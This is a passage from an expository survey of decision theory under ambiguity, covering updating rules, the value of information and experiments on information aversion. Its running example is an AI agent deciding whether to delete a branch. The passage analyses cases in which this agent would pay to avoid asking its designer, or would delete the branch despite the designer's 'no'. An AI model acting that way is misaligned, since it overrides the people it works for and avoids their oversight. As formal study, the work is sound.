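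Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use an example from the economist Jörg Stoye to show how far a regret-based plan can stray from the evidence. In a trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on one treatment and 99 of 100 on another. The minimax regret rule for this kind of trial scores each treatment by how many recoveries it has beyond half its patients. The first treatment scores 50 and the second 49, so the rule picks the first. Lim and Park show that any prior that justifies this rule must assign probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 0.023, although the observed difference is 0.44. A trial this lopsided would almost never occur if coin tosses assigned the patients, as the rule assumes. Still, in their simulations with 1,000 observations, the rule also passes over treatments that an ordinary statistical test would favour, most noticeably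 when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

### A separate value of information for each rule

The same question can have a different value under each decision rule. In the table, q lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the value under minimax regret is how much asking reduces the worst-case regret.

| Decision rule | After a "no" | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a single known q | deletes if q is below 0.7, leaves if above | 0 to 0.2 |
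| Worst case, plan fixed in advance | deletes | 0 |
| Worst case, choice made after the answer | leaves | −0.2 |
| Minimax regret, plan fixed in advance | deletes half the time | 0.1 |
| Minimax regret, choice made after the answer | deletes 40% of the time | 0.08 |
| Permissive rule | may delete or leave | no single value |

Analysts who are unsure of the right prior often compute the ordinary value of information under each candidate and report the range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) shows that the value to an agent that follows a rule such as maxmin can fall outside that range. In the proof, one action yields 1 in the first of two states and −1 in the second, another action does the reverse, and nothing is known about which state holds. Under any single prior, learning the state is worth between 0 and 1. A worst-case agent values either action at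 −1 beforehand and can be sure of 1 once it knows the state, so the information is worth 2 to it. If the agent may choose between the actions by tossing a coin, it can guarantee an average of 0 beforehand, and the information is worth only 1, which is within the range.

Iskandar also works through a decision about a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the reference prior and between £84 and £514 across the whole set of priors. Under the worst-case rule it is worth about £189, which does lie inside that range. The drug is the better choice under some of the priors and standard care is better under others, so reporting only the £329 figure would hide that the choice of treatment depends on the prior.

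Iskandar also confirms that information never has negative value to a worst-case agent if its available plans include those that ignore the information. Without those plans the value can be negative, and it is −0.5 in one constructed case. This does not contradict the results of Wakker and of Bradley and Steele, because Iskandar compares plans fixed in advance. Iskandar remarks that an analyst deciding which research to fund can always choose not to act on inconclusive findings. A worst-case agent that chooses after the answer does not have that freedom.

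Under the worst-case rule, which Iskandar calls the lower-expectation rule, perfect information never has negative value, whether or not the agent can commit to a plan. Once the agent knows exactly which state holds, the same act is best under every prior, so it makes no difference whether the agent chose its plan before or after the answer. Wakker's die roll and the name of the urn both leave some uncertainty, so the worst-case rule can reverse the earlier choice. In the branch example, therefore, a worst-case agent that knows its designer is perfectly reliable values the question as a Bayesian does.

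### Trusting a better-informed self

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) offers another sense in which agents with sets of priors value evidence, which doesn't involve a theory of sequential choice. In this sense, an agent values evidence if it treats its better-informed self as an expert.

It is hard to say what trusting an expert means when both parties have ranges of probabilities. If it means adopting the expert's range, dilation causes a problem. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, which resembles the two-urn bet, an observer knows that a coin is fair but also knows that seeing it land will dilate her probability for heads. If she must adopt the range she expects to have after the toss, she should give up her probability of one half before it.

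Molinari requires agreement on bets, not on ranges. An agent trusts an expert if, supposing that the expert finds a bet favourable under every prior in the expert's set, the agent finds it favourable under every prior in its own. An equivalent version uses a sealed box. In a choice between two options, the box holds the option the expert definitely prefers, or a default option if there is none. An agent that trusts the expert prefers the box to the default whenever the two might differ.

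Molinari proves that every agent with a set of priors trusts its updated self in this sense, as long as the possible answers form a partition and every prior gives every possibility a positive probability. The proof works by adding up the cases in which the agent would take a bet. If the bet is favourable under every updated prior after each of certain answers, a policy of taking it only when one of those answers comes is favourable under every original prior.

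In the branch example with q between 0.5 and 0.9, the later self definitely prefers deletion after a "yes" and has no definite preference after a "no". If the default is to leave the branch, the box means asking and obeying, which is worth at least 0.2 under every prior, so the agent prefers it to always leaving the branch. If the default is to delete, the box always contains deletion, so the earlier and later selves have nothing to disagree about. The earlier self never has reason to distrust a definite preference of the later self. The conflict arises because the worst-case rule makes the agent leave the branch after a "no", when some of its priors favour leaving and others favour deletion.

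This supports Bradley and Steele's diagnosis, at least for choices between two options. Molinari has not extended the result to larger menus, where favourable bets alone do not determine which options are E-admissible, and acknowledges that supporters of the worst-case rule may reject this notion of a favourable bet. Trust of this kind does not guarantee that the agent will ask. Under maximality, Molinari's agents may still pay to avoid free evidence, because an agent can trust a later self's definite preferences without knowing what that self will do when it has none.

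## How a set of priors should update on the designer's answer

After a "no", the worst-case agent keeps the branch because the designer's reliability is still 0.9 under one of its priors. But an agent that expected a "yes" could also take the "no" as evidence that the designer is careless, drop the priors with high reliability, and delete the branch. Whether it keeps or deletes the branch depends on its updating rule.

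### The two standard rules

Let C be the set of priors and E the answer. The updated set is

full Bayesian updating: { P(· | E) : P ∈ C }

maximum-likelihood updating: { P(· | E) : P ∈ C and P(E) = max over Q in C of Q(E) }

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, attribute the maximum-likelihood rule to Arthur Dempster (1967) and Glenn Shafer (1976). Applied work more often uses full Bayesian updating.

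Each rule corresponds to a condition on preferences. Pires gave the condition for full Bayesian updating in 2002. If an agent is indifferent between an act f and a sure payoff x after hearing E, then beforehand it must be indifferent between x and a plan that gives f if E happens and x if it does not. In the branch example with q between 0.5 and 0.9, deletion after a "no" has a worst case of −0.59. Beforehand, the plan "delete after a 'no', and take −0.59 after a 'yes'" is also worth −0.59, as the condition requires.

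Gilboa and Schmeidler characterized maximum-likelihood updating in 1993 by assigning the best possible outcome, instead of x, to the case where E does not happen. They interpreted this as pessimism, because the agent judges its remaining prospects as though it had just missed the best outcome. The worst prior for such an agent is the one that makes E most likely, so it keeps that prior.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2021) shows that their condition works only for some worst-case agents. For the rest, the best outcome may not be good enough to make the agent worry mainly about E. In the branch example, the payoff after a "yes" would have to be at least 2.5 before q = 0.5 became the worst prior for deleting after a "no", but no payoff in the example exceeds 1. Cheng replaces the best outcome with a sufficiently good one, whose level depends on the act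 and the answer, giving the first axioms for the rule that cover every worst-case agent.

### What each rule makes of one answer

The chance of a "no" is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. It is 0.50 if the designer's answers are random (q = 0.5) and 0.34 if they are 90% reliable (q = 0.9). Maximum likelihood updating therefore keeps only q = 0.5, under which the "no" is uninformative, so the agent's probability stays at 0.70. The table gives the probability that the designer wants the deletion.

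| Range for q | Answer | Full Bayesian updating | Reliability that maximum likelihood keeps | Maximum-likelihood updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | "yes" | 0.70–0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | "no" | 0.21–0.70 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | "yes" | 0.37–0.90 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | "no" | 0.37–0.90 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

With q between 0.5 and 0.9, the full Bayesian agent keeps the branch after the designer says "no", while the maximum-likelihood agent deletes it. The maximum-likelihood agent believes the designer is careful when the designer agrees with it and guessing when the designer disagrees.

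With q between 0.2 and 0.8, the designer most likely to answer "no" is one who usually says the opposite of what they mean, so the agent takes a "no" as a sign that deletion is wanted. Either answer raises its probability that deletion is wanted from 0.70 to 0.90, and it knows this before it asks. Like Das's person looking at the wall, it can then do better by deciding first. If it can also archive the branch for a sure payoff of 0.5, it would archive before asking but delete after either answer, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid the question.

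The two rules differ here only because the agent already leans towards deletion. If it began at 0.5, a "no" would be equally likely under every value of q, so maximum likelihood would keep every prior.

For any range of q that starts at 0.5 or above, the maximum-likelihood agent, like the resolute agent, obeys a single "no" only if the bottom of the range is above 0.7. So the maximum-likelihood agent never has a reason to refuse a single question about deleting or leaving, but it often asks and then ignores the answer.

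### The case for and against each rule

Kovach (2022), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, argues that full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood updating are both extreme. In his example, Kate consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay level or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The experts had given this news probabilities of 42%, 83% and 92%. With full Bayesian updating, she still takes the first expert as seriously as the others. With maximum likelihood, she listens only to the third, although the second had given the news almost as high a probability.

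The best argument for full Bayesian updating is that one answer is seldom strong enough evidence to rule out a prior. A "no" is 0.68 times as likely from a 90% reliable designer as from one who guesses, and few people would reject a hypothesis on that ratio. If the agent knows only that the designer's reliability is between 0.5 and 0.9, dropping most of that range after one reply would mean acting on knowledge it doesn't have.

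Full Bayesian updating also never depends on the order of the evidence. Maximum likelihood updating can, because the agent never recovers a prior it has dropped. Suppose the designer answers the same question three times and the agent updates after each reply. If it hears "yes", "no", "no", the "yes" leaves only q = 0.9, its probability ends at 0.21, and it keeps the branch. If it hears "no", "no", "yes", the first "no" leaves only q = 0.5, its probability stays at 0.70, and it deletes the branch. Kovach calls this a primacy effect and shows that among the rules that drop priors by likelihood, only the limiting case that drops none is sure to avoid it. An agent can also avoid it by keeping the whole record and updating its original set on all of it at once, but it must then remember priors it has stopped using.

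Maximum likelihood also has a strong argument in its favor. A set of priors is a set of hypotheses, and evidence should be able to count against them. Ignoring likelihood also leaves an agent open to manipulation. Cheng revisits an example in which a speaker sends a message from one of two devices without revealing which. The listener's response to one message depends on what it would mean if it came from the second device. The speaker gains most when the second device would almost never send that message, and a full Bayesian listener still responds as the speaker wants. This gain vanishes if the listener gives any weight to likelihood. However, Cheng also finds a pair of devices, equally likely to send each message, with which the speaker still does better than with ordinary evidence.

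### Learning how reliable the designer is

The argument for using likelihood grows stronger as evidence accumulates. Suppose the designer says "no" to the same question n times, with independent mistakes. (Real designers are likely to repeat a misunderstanding, so this overstates how much the replies add.) Such a record has probability

0.7(1 − q)ⁿ + 0.3qⁿ

Here the agent updates on the whole record at once.

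| "No"s in a row | Probability of the record if q = 0.5 | If q = 0.9 | Chance deletion is wanted, full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.21–0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03–0.70 | 0.03–0.70 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.003–0.70 | 0.003 |

After two "no"s, q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 explain the record equally well, so maximum likelihood keeps both and the agent leaves the branch in place. After three, maximum likelihood switches to q = 0.9, because it is more likely that a careful designer wants to keep the branch and says so three times than that a careless one answers "no" three times by chance. Full Bayesian updating never discards q = 0.5, however many answers come, so the top of its range stays at 0.70.

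This does no harm while the designer keeps saying "no", because the full Bayesian agent leaves the branch throughout. But it makes the agent undervalue the next question. Suppose the agent compares ten past answers with what the designer turned out to want, and nine were right. That record is about 40 times as likely at q = 0.9 as at q = 0.5. Maximum likelihood updating therefore selects q = 0.9, which makes a new question worth 0.2. Under full Bayesian updating, the record changes nothing, because each prior assigns probability 1 to its own q. The agent still values a question at −0.2, and would do so even after a thousand correct answers.

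One remedy is to choose priors that evidence can change. Suppose every prior divides its probability between q = 0.5 and q = 0.9, with at least 0.1 on each. At the start, the average reliability ranges from 0.54 to 0.86 across the priors, and a question is worth −0.16. After nine correct answers out of ten, full Bayesian updating narrows the range to between 0.83 and 0.90, and a question is worth 0.13. So a worst-case agent can learn about its designer without dropping any prior, but only if none of its priors is certain about the designer.

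Maximum likelihood also leaves an agent some reason to avoid questions. The agent would not mind asking once. But if it plans to ask three times and update on all three replies together, it knows that three "no"s will make it stop. At q = 0.5 this would lower its payoff by 0.05 on average, so it would give up as much as 0.05 to avoid asking all three.

### Rules in between

Several economists have proposed rules that drop some priors but not all. Cheng's relative maximum likelihood mixes the whole set with the part of it that made the answer most likely. If C\* is that part and α is a weight between 0 and 1, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in

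αC\* + (1 − α)C

A weight α of 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and a weight of 1 gives maximum likelihood. After a "no" in the branch example, C\* contains only q = 0.5, so the mixture contains every reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 − 0.4α. The agent obeys the "no" if the mixture contains a value above 0.7, which requires α to be less than 0.5. Cheng shows that when α is 0.5, such an agent values a bet exactly as if it knew the reliability to be halfway between the extremes. Here the extremes are 0.5 and 0.9, so the halfway point is 0.7, where a "no" leaves the agent indifferent.

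Cheng derives the rule by weakening the axioms for both extremes. One of the new axioms allows the agent to value a plan beforehand at less or more than its later preferences would imply, depending on what it would get if the answer did not come. The weight may differ between answers unless a further axiom fixes it.

Kovach's partial Bayesian updating uses a cut-off. The agent keeps a prior if it gave the answer at least a share ρ of the highest probability that any prior gave it:

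P(E) ≥ ρ · max over Q in C of Q(E)

The priors give a "no" probabilities from 0.34 to 0.50, so a cut-off ρ of up to 0.68 drops none of them. A higher cut-off drops the highest reliabilities, but some above 0.7 remain as long as ρ is less than 0.84, so the agent obeys the "no" up to about that point. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule also cuts the range off at 0.7 in this case, but it does so to preserve the agent's plan, regardless of how likely the answer was.

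Kovach proves that a higher cut-off makes an agent less averse to ambiguity after the answer. If his cut-off keeps one prior, it must also keep every prior that gave the answer a higher probability. Cheng's rule can break this requirement because it shrinks the set towards C\* and depends on the set's shape. In one of Kovach's examples, Cheng's rule drops a prior that gave the observed event a probability of 0.80 and keeps one that gave it 0.65. Cheng regards this as a reasonable consequence of taking the original set seriously. If the priors are competing hypotheses about a designer, though, it is hard to justify giving up Kovach's requirement.

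An intermediate rule can lead to a preference that neither extreme rule produces. In another of Kovach's examples, Kate learns that a ball from an urn is not yellow. Both extreme rules make her indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. With a cut-off of one half, she drops some of the priors that favoured blue and prefers red.

Tang applies likelihood differently. Tang (2020), in *A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information*, replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with the highest likelihood of the answer in each state separately. After a "no", that is 0.5 if the designer wants the deletion and 0.9 if they do not, which gives

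(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56

so the agent deletes. The rule always yields a single probability when the agent started with one, and the order of independent answers does not affect it. With q between 0.2 and 0.8, the highest likelihoods are both 0.8 and cancel, so either answer leaves the agent at 0.70. More answers do not help, because each one cancels in the same way. If the highest and lowest reliabilities the agent considers average more than one half, as 0.5 and 0.9 do, Tang shows that it eventually learns the truth, provided the real reliability is above one half and stays fixed.

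The drawback is that the calculation combines a designer of reliability 0.5 with one of reliability 0.9, though no single designer can have both. Maximum likelihood would give the same 0.56 if the designer could be careful when they want to keep a branch and careless when they want to delete one. Tang also shows that someone who can choose how messages arise can get almost anything they want from an agent that uses this rule, which is a serious defect if other parties can send it messages.

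The next table compares the rules for q between 0.5 and 0.9, when the agent updates on the record as a whole.

| Updating rule | Chance deletion is wanted, after one "no" | Act | After three "no"s | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0.21–0.70 | leave | 0.003–0.70 | leave |
| Relative maximum likelihood, weight 0.25 | 0.37–0.70 | leave | 0.003–0.44 | leave |
| Relative maximum likelihood, weight 0.75 | 0.61–0.70 | delete | 0.003–0.11 | leave |
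| Partial Bayesian, cut-off 0.7 | 0.25–0.70 | leave | 0.003–0.04 | leave |
| Partial Bayesian, cut-off 0.9 | 0.58–0.70 | delete | 0.003–0.008 | leave |
| Tang's rule | 0.56 | delete | 0.29 | leave |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.70 | delete | 0.003 | leave |

The rules give different results after one "no" but the same result after three. Unlike full Bayesian updating, they all let the agent learn from a long record. For example, with a cut-off of one half, if nine of ten checked answers were right, the range for q narrows to between 0.75 and 0.90, and a new question is worth 0.05. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used a rule with a fixed cut-off to study long-run learning in 2007, before Kovach gave it axioms.

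### Proxy updating

Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) object to dilation in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*. They require that not all news can be bad news, meaning that if a bet is worth at most some amount after every possible answer, it must be worth at most that amount beforehand.

Both standard rules violate this. In one of their examples, someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be labelled R or G. If it is R, a second ball comes from an urn of 12 balls with at least 4 red and at least 2 green. If it is G, the second ball comes from an urn of 12 with at least 4 green and at least 2 red. The agent sees only the second ball and holds a bet that pays 1 if the first was R. Before the agent sees the second ball, the bet is worth 1/2. Under full Bayesian updating and the worst-case rule, it is worth 1/3 after a red ball and 1/6 after a green one.

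Maximum likelihood fails in a second example. One urn holds two red balls and two green, and another holds four balls with at least one of each colour. A fair draw picks one of the urns, and the agent bets that it is the first. The agent then sees a ball drawn from the chosen urn. Whichever colour appears, the agent assumes that the second urn held three balls of that colour, and the value of the bet falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

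Proxy updating avoids both results because the agent settles the ambiguity about the answer before the answer arrives. The agent replaces each unknown urn with a stand-in that splits the balls of undetermined colour evenly, and then applies Bayes' rule. In the 12-ball example, the stand-in for the first urn has 7 red balls and 5 green, and the stand-in for the second has 5 red and 7 green. The bet is worth 7/12 after red and 5/12 after green. In the other example, the stand-in urn is half red and half green, so its ball carries no information and the bet stays at 1/2.

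The formula applies only to sets of priors that can be described by assigning fixed amounts of probability to groups of states and leaving open how each amount is divided within its group. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that messages which are either truthful or misleading do not fit this description, and neither does a designer with one unknown reliability. The branch example does fit if the designer's reliability can depend on what they want and lies between 0.5 and 0.9 in each case. The proxy then uses 0.7 for both cases. A "yes" raises the agent's probability to 0.84, and a "no" lowers it to exactly 0.50, which leaves the agent indifferent about deleting.

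Gul and Pesendorfer's condition does not ensure that the agent wants to ask. Their agents value a decision by working backwards, so this agent assigns a value of 0.69 to a "yes" and 0 to a "no". It then weights these values by its original set of priors, under which the chance of a "yes" could be as low as 0.38. Asking is therefore worth 0.26, less than the 0.4 from deleting at once, even though a "yes" would be good news.

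Gul and Pesendorfer also described their rule as full Bayesian updating of the smaller set of priors that give each answer its proxy probability. *Corrigendum to “Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables from Choquet to Maxmin Expected Utility”* (Strzalecki and Toikka, 2025) showed that this set is generally too large. The error would matter here because their set gives a range from 0.36 to 0.64 after a "no", and a worst-case agent would leave the branch.

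The differences between the rules can persist however much evidence arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a long series of yes/no signals that are 2/3 reliable, except that with some small probability they could follow any pattern at all. Under full Bayesian updating, the value of a bet on either state falls to 0, whatever the signals show. Under maximum likelihood updating, the probability stays at its original value, because the prior that best explains any record is one that makes that record certain. Under proxy updating, the agent becomes certain if the share of "yes" signals settles below 0.42 or above 0.58, and keeps the original probability if it settles in between. So maximum likelihood works well in the branch example only because the agent's priors allow just a few simple kinds of designer. If they allowed a designer whose replies follow an arbitrary script, the agent could learn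 nothing from any record of replies under that rule.

### Signals of unknown quality and sources one does not trust

Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study how an agent should form beliefs from repeated signals whose precision could be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, an agent that decides in advance how to interpret the signals ignores them, since they might all be noise. Che and colleagues instead use minimax regret, which compares the agent's belief with that of someone who knows the precision. Starting from even odds, the agent moves to 3/4 after one signal, halfway between ignoring it and believing it completely.

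An agent like this eventually learns the truth if the signals carry any information, but it learns slowly. With n signals, its error shrinks roughly as e^(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas the error of someone who knows the precision shrinks exponentially in n. With enough signals, the agent always infers too little from them, because it guards against the possibility that they are barely informative. The result depends on the agent choosing one way of reading the data before seeing any. If it picked a new worst-case precision after each signal, more signals would not reduce its regret at all. Full Bayesian updating has much the same trouble with the designer's past answers.

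Noor and Yang study how far to trust a single message. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, observe that Bayes' rule with a known source depends only on the ratio of likelihoods. Making a signal ten times rarer in every state does not change what it means. They drop this property, keep the other axioms that characterize Bayesian updating, and prove that the agent must then update as

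P(ω | s) ∝ [τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω)] · P(ω)

Here ω is the state, s the signal, σ the stated way signals arise, ρ an alternative the agent has in mind, and τ its degree of trust in σ. The agent is still Bayesian but unsure about the source. The paper's example is an email in which a colleague asks for money, a request so unlikely that the reader suspects a scam.

Suppose the agent believes its designer is 0.9 reliable and receives a "no" in a language the designer has never used. A reliable designer would send such a reply with probability 0.009 if they want to keep the branch and 0.001 if they want it deleted. The ratio is nine to one, as for an ordinary "no", so with complete trust the probability that deletion is wanted falls to 0.21. With trust of 0.9, and a 5% chance of such a reply from some other source whatever the designer wants, it falls only to 0.51. An ordinary "no" would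 lower it to 0.28 with the same trust, if the other source were equally likely to say "yes" or "no". The agent discounts the strange reply because a reliable designer would be unlikely to send it in either case, which is a better reason than that the reply disagrees with the agent.

Both approaches need some account of how messages arise. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*, consider an agent without one. It treats a message as a constraint on its beliefs and moves to the nearest belief that satisfies the constraint. If the designer writes "I'm at least 60% sure I want to keep it", the agent's probability that the designer wants deletion falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If the designer writes "I'm no more than 80% sure I want it gone", the probability stays at 0.70. In a weaker version for imperfect sources, the agent moves only part of the way.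 Moving halfway after the first message would take it to 0.55, and it would still delete.

Dominiak and colleagues also prove that if nothing limits how messages relate to the truth, essentially any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule. An agent that is free to choose its explanation of a reply after reading it can therefore justify ignoring any reply.

### Whether the answer or the guess is at fault

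When the designer says "no" to an agent that expected "yes", either the answer or the agent's guess is wrong. Maximum likelihood updating attributes the disagreement entirely to a wrong answer. Full Bayesian updating keeps both explanations without weighing them against each other, and under the worst-case rule the agent then acts on the one in which its guess is wrong. A Bayesian gives some weight to each explanation. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 before it asks.

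| "No"s in a row | Probability that q = 0.9 | Probability that deletion is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The first "no" lowers the agent's trust in the designer, the second returns it to exactly where it started, and later ones raise it above that level, while every "no" makes the agent's guess less likely. These directions hold for any starting weight on the two reliabilities short of certainty, so they do not depend on the even split, an assumption for which an agent facing real ambiguity has no basis.

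An unexpected answer is evidence of carelessness, but maximum likelihood overstates that evidence by treating a likelihood ratio of 0.68 as certainty. The mistake is serious for an agent that consults its designer once per decision, because most of its decisions never reach a third "no". Unless the agent already thinks the designer is more reliable than its own guess, a single reply cannot stop a deletion it was inclined to make.

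Always blaming the guess also does harm, and more so the better the guess is. If the guess were 0.95 instead of 0.7, based on thousands of similar branches, a "no" from a designer of reliability 0.9 would lower it only to 0.68, and obeying would usually be a mistake. The agent can tell much better whether to blame the guess or the answer if it has other evidence about the designer, such as how past answers turned out. If nine of ten checked answers were right, even the maximum-likelihood estimate of reliability from the whole record is about 0.89 after a new "no". The probability that deletion is wanted then falls to 0.23, and the agent leaves the branch.

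## Experiments on whether people refuse information under ambiguity

An agent that updates every prior and judges by the worst case refuses some free information. Economists have tested whether people do the same, using urns, bets and small cash prizes. The two experiments that test refusal most directly seem to conflict. In one, most participants gave up money to avoid betting with true information. In the other, most ambiguity-averse participants did not react to a message that might have been false.

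### Giving up money to bet without a true fact

In late 2019, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, had 115 people at the University of Heidelberg bet on balls from two boxes. Each box held 21 balls. Five were green and carried the number 1, and five were blue and carried a 2. The other eleven were either green with a 3 or blue with a 4, and the participants did not know how many there were of each. Three of their choices show whether information had a negative value for them:

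1. They chose between two bets on a ball from box U, knowing nothing about the ball. One bet paid €10 for a 1 or a 2, the other paid €10 for a 3 or a 4, and a losing bet paid €4.
2. One of the participants drew a ball from box K, and everyone learned its colour but not its number. They then chose between the same two bets on this ball, with 50 cents added to every payoff.
3. They chose between the bet they had picked for box U and the bet they had picked for box K.

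In the third choice, 71 of the 115 participants (61.7%) picked box U, giving up 50 cents to bet without knowing the colour.

The bet on a 3 or a 4 wins with probability 11/21, because it pays on all eleven uncertain balls, however they split between 3s and 4s. Economists call this a hedge against ambiguity. Once a participant hears "green", the ball can only be a 1 or a 3. The box has five 1s and anything from zero to eleven 3s, so the same bet now wins with a probability between 0 and 11/16. Hearing "blue" has the same effect, because the number of 4s is also unknown.

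Someone with a single prior and no reason to expect more 3s than 4s still thinks the bet has an 11/21 chance of winning after seeing either colour, so she takes the extra 50 cents. Under the worst-case rule with full Bayesian updating, the choice depends on how wide her range of priors is. Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that a risk-neutral person who thinks the box has between four and seven 3s needs a 48-cent bonus to accept the informed bet. By the same formula, someone who considers every split possible needs about €1.27.

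In the branch example, suppose two colleagues each created half of the old branches. The agent knows that the designer wants 70% of all these branches deleted, but not how that share differs between the two colleagues' branches. A log truthfully names the creator of the branch the agent is considering deleting. Whichever colleague it names, the chance that the designer wants the branch deleted could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Deletion then has a worst-case value of −0.2, so the agent leaves the branch. Reading the log lowers the value of the decision from 0.4 to 0.

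Two further choices measured ambiguity aversion using Ellsberg's method. Participants chose between betting on 1 and betting on 3, then between betting on "1 or 4" and betting on "3 or 4". An ambiguity-averse person prefers the bet with a known number of winning balls both times. Of the 39 people who chose this way, 30 gave up the bonus (77%), compared with 41 of the other 76 (54%). Kops and Pasichnichenko take this as support for the theories that link refusal to ambiguity aversion. But 37 of the 71 people who gave up the bonus were ambiguity-neutral by this measure, so the link is looser than that suggests. Something besides ambiguity aversion probably made the informed bet unattractive, though two choices may misclassify some people.

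Kops and Pasichnichenko also checked for other explanations. Participants might have thought that the two boxes had different contents, but the gap between their estimates for the two boxes did not differ reliably between those who gave up the bonus and those who kept it. Indifference would not explain the choice either, because an indifferent person has no reason to give up 50 cents, and the main result held after excluding people who reported only a very weak preference. Those who gave up the bonus also lost more confidence between the first and second choices, 1.14 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.41 for the others.

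The participants already knew the colour when they made the third choice, so they declined to bet with the information, which is slightly different from declining to hear it. But their choice shows that knowing the colour made the bet worth at least 50 cents less to them. A person who foresaw that drop in value would have a reason not to ask about the colour.

The journal version, *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2023), again concludes that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that this is associated with ambiguity aversion. It adds that neither a dislike of complexity nor ambiguity about the information's reliability can explain the result.

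### A message that may be false

In most versions of the branch example, the agent doubts the answer itself. Shishkin and Ortoleva tested this kind of doubt on 91 Princeton undergraduates and analysed the answers of 89. Each participant picked one of two colours and priced a bet that paid 20 dollars if a ball of that colour was drawn from an urn holding 50 balls of each. They then priced a similar bet after a computer had told them which colour it had drawn. Whether the computer's report was true depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100, which held chips of two colours in unknown proportions.

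Suppose a participant thinks that the message is true with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Her bet wins with probability 0.5 before the message and between 0.2 and 0.8 after it, whichever colour the message names and whichever colour she bets on. If she updates every prior and follows the worst-case rule, her price for the bet should fall from 10 dollars to 4. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same fall, because the two messages are equally likely under every prior. A participant who seeks ambiguity, and so judges the bet by the best prior, should raise her price.

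Shishkin and Ortoleva identified these attitudes by comparing the price for the 50/50 urn with the price for an urn of unknown composition. They classed 35 participants as ambiguity-averse, 37 as neutral and 17 as ambiguity-seeking. The median ambiguity-averse participant priced the unknown urn 2.50 dollars lower. The message produced a median change of zero in the ambiguity-averse participants' prices, but it would have cut them by as much as 2.50 dollars if these participants had treated the bag of chips like the unknown urn. Of the 35, 57% kept the same price, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. Among the ambiguity-seeking participants, 59% raised their prices, and the median increase was 1 dollar.

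To measure the value of the message, Shishkin and Ortoleva let participants choose between betting with and without it while the prize changed by up to 5 dollars in either direction. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants valued the message at zero, and 37% gave it a negative value. But 43% of the ambiguity-neutral participants also gave it a negative value, although in theory the message should not matter to them. Most ambiguity-seeking participants valued the message at zero, even though such messages had raised their prices.

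These results are evidence against both standard updating rules as descriptions of how people behave, at least when combined with the worst-case rule. They fit Hanany and Klibanoff's rule better, since an ambiguity-averse person who keeps to her original plan bets as if she had heard nothing. They also fit the idea behind proxy updating, that not all news can be bad news. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may instead use a standard rule but first decide whether to take in the message, and ignore it when it would only make them worse off.

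The increase among the ambiguity-seeking is less certain, because someone who accidentally underprices the first bet looks ambiguity-seeking and then seems to raise her price after the message. Among the ambiguity-averse, the same kind of error would make prices fall, so the finding that they did not fall is more reliable. Shishkin and Ortoleva's 2023 journal version reports the same pattern in both groups.

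Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, tested whether people put a lower price on a bet on an urn of unknown composition after a draw from it. In their first experiment, 66 students priced bets on a second draw while imagining the colour of the first. In the second, 41 people saw actual draws. The ambiguity-averse tended to raise their prices after a draw, though dilation should have lowered them. However, the price of the first bet on the unknown urn is used to measure both ambiguity aversion and the change in price, so careless pricing alone could produce this pattern. The participants' comments fit dilation a little better. One person said after the first draw that seeing the colour had made prediction harder, and nine said so after the second.

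### How both results can hold

The table shows what a worst-case agent would do in the two main experiments under different ways of handling information and, for comparison, what an agent with a single prior would do. In each case the agent has no reason to favour one colour over the other.

| Way of handling the information | True colour, with a 50-cent bonus | Message that may be false |
|---|---|---|
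| Single prior | takes the informed bet | keeps the same price |
| Worst case, updating every prior | refuses it if the range is wide enough | lowers the price |
| Worst case, maximum likelihood | takes the informed bet | lowers the price |
| Worst case, plan fixed in advance | takes the informed bet | keeps the same price |
| What ambiguity-averse participants did | 77% refused it | 57% kept the same price, 31% lowered it |

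The maximum-likelihood agent takes the informed bet in Heidelberg because, after hearing "green", it keeps only the prior with the most green balls. If it initially considered every split possible, it then believes there are eleven 3s, and its chance of winning rises from 11/21 to 11/16. After "blue", it believes there are eleven 4s. An agent with a fixed plan bets on "3 or 4" whatever the colour. It wins with probability 11/21, as before, and also collects the bonus.

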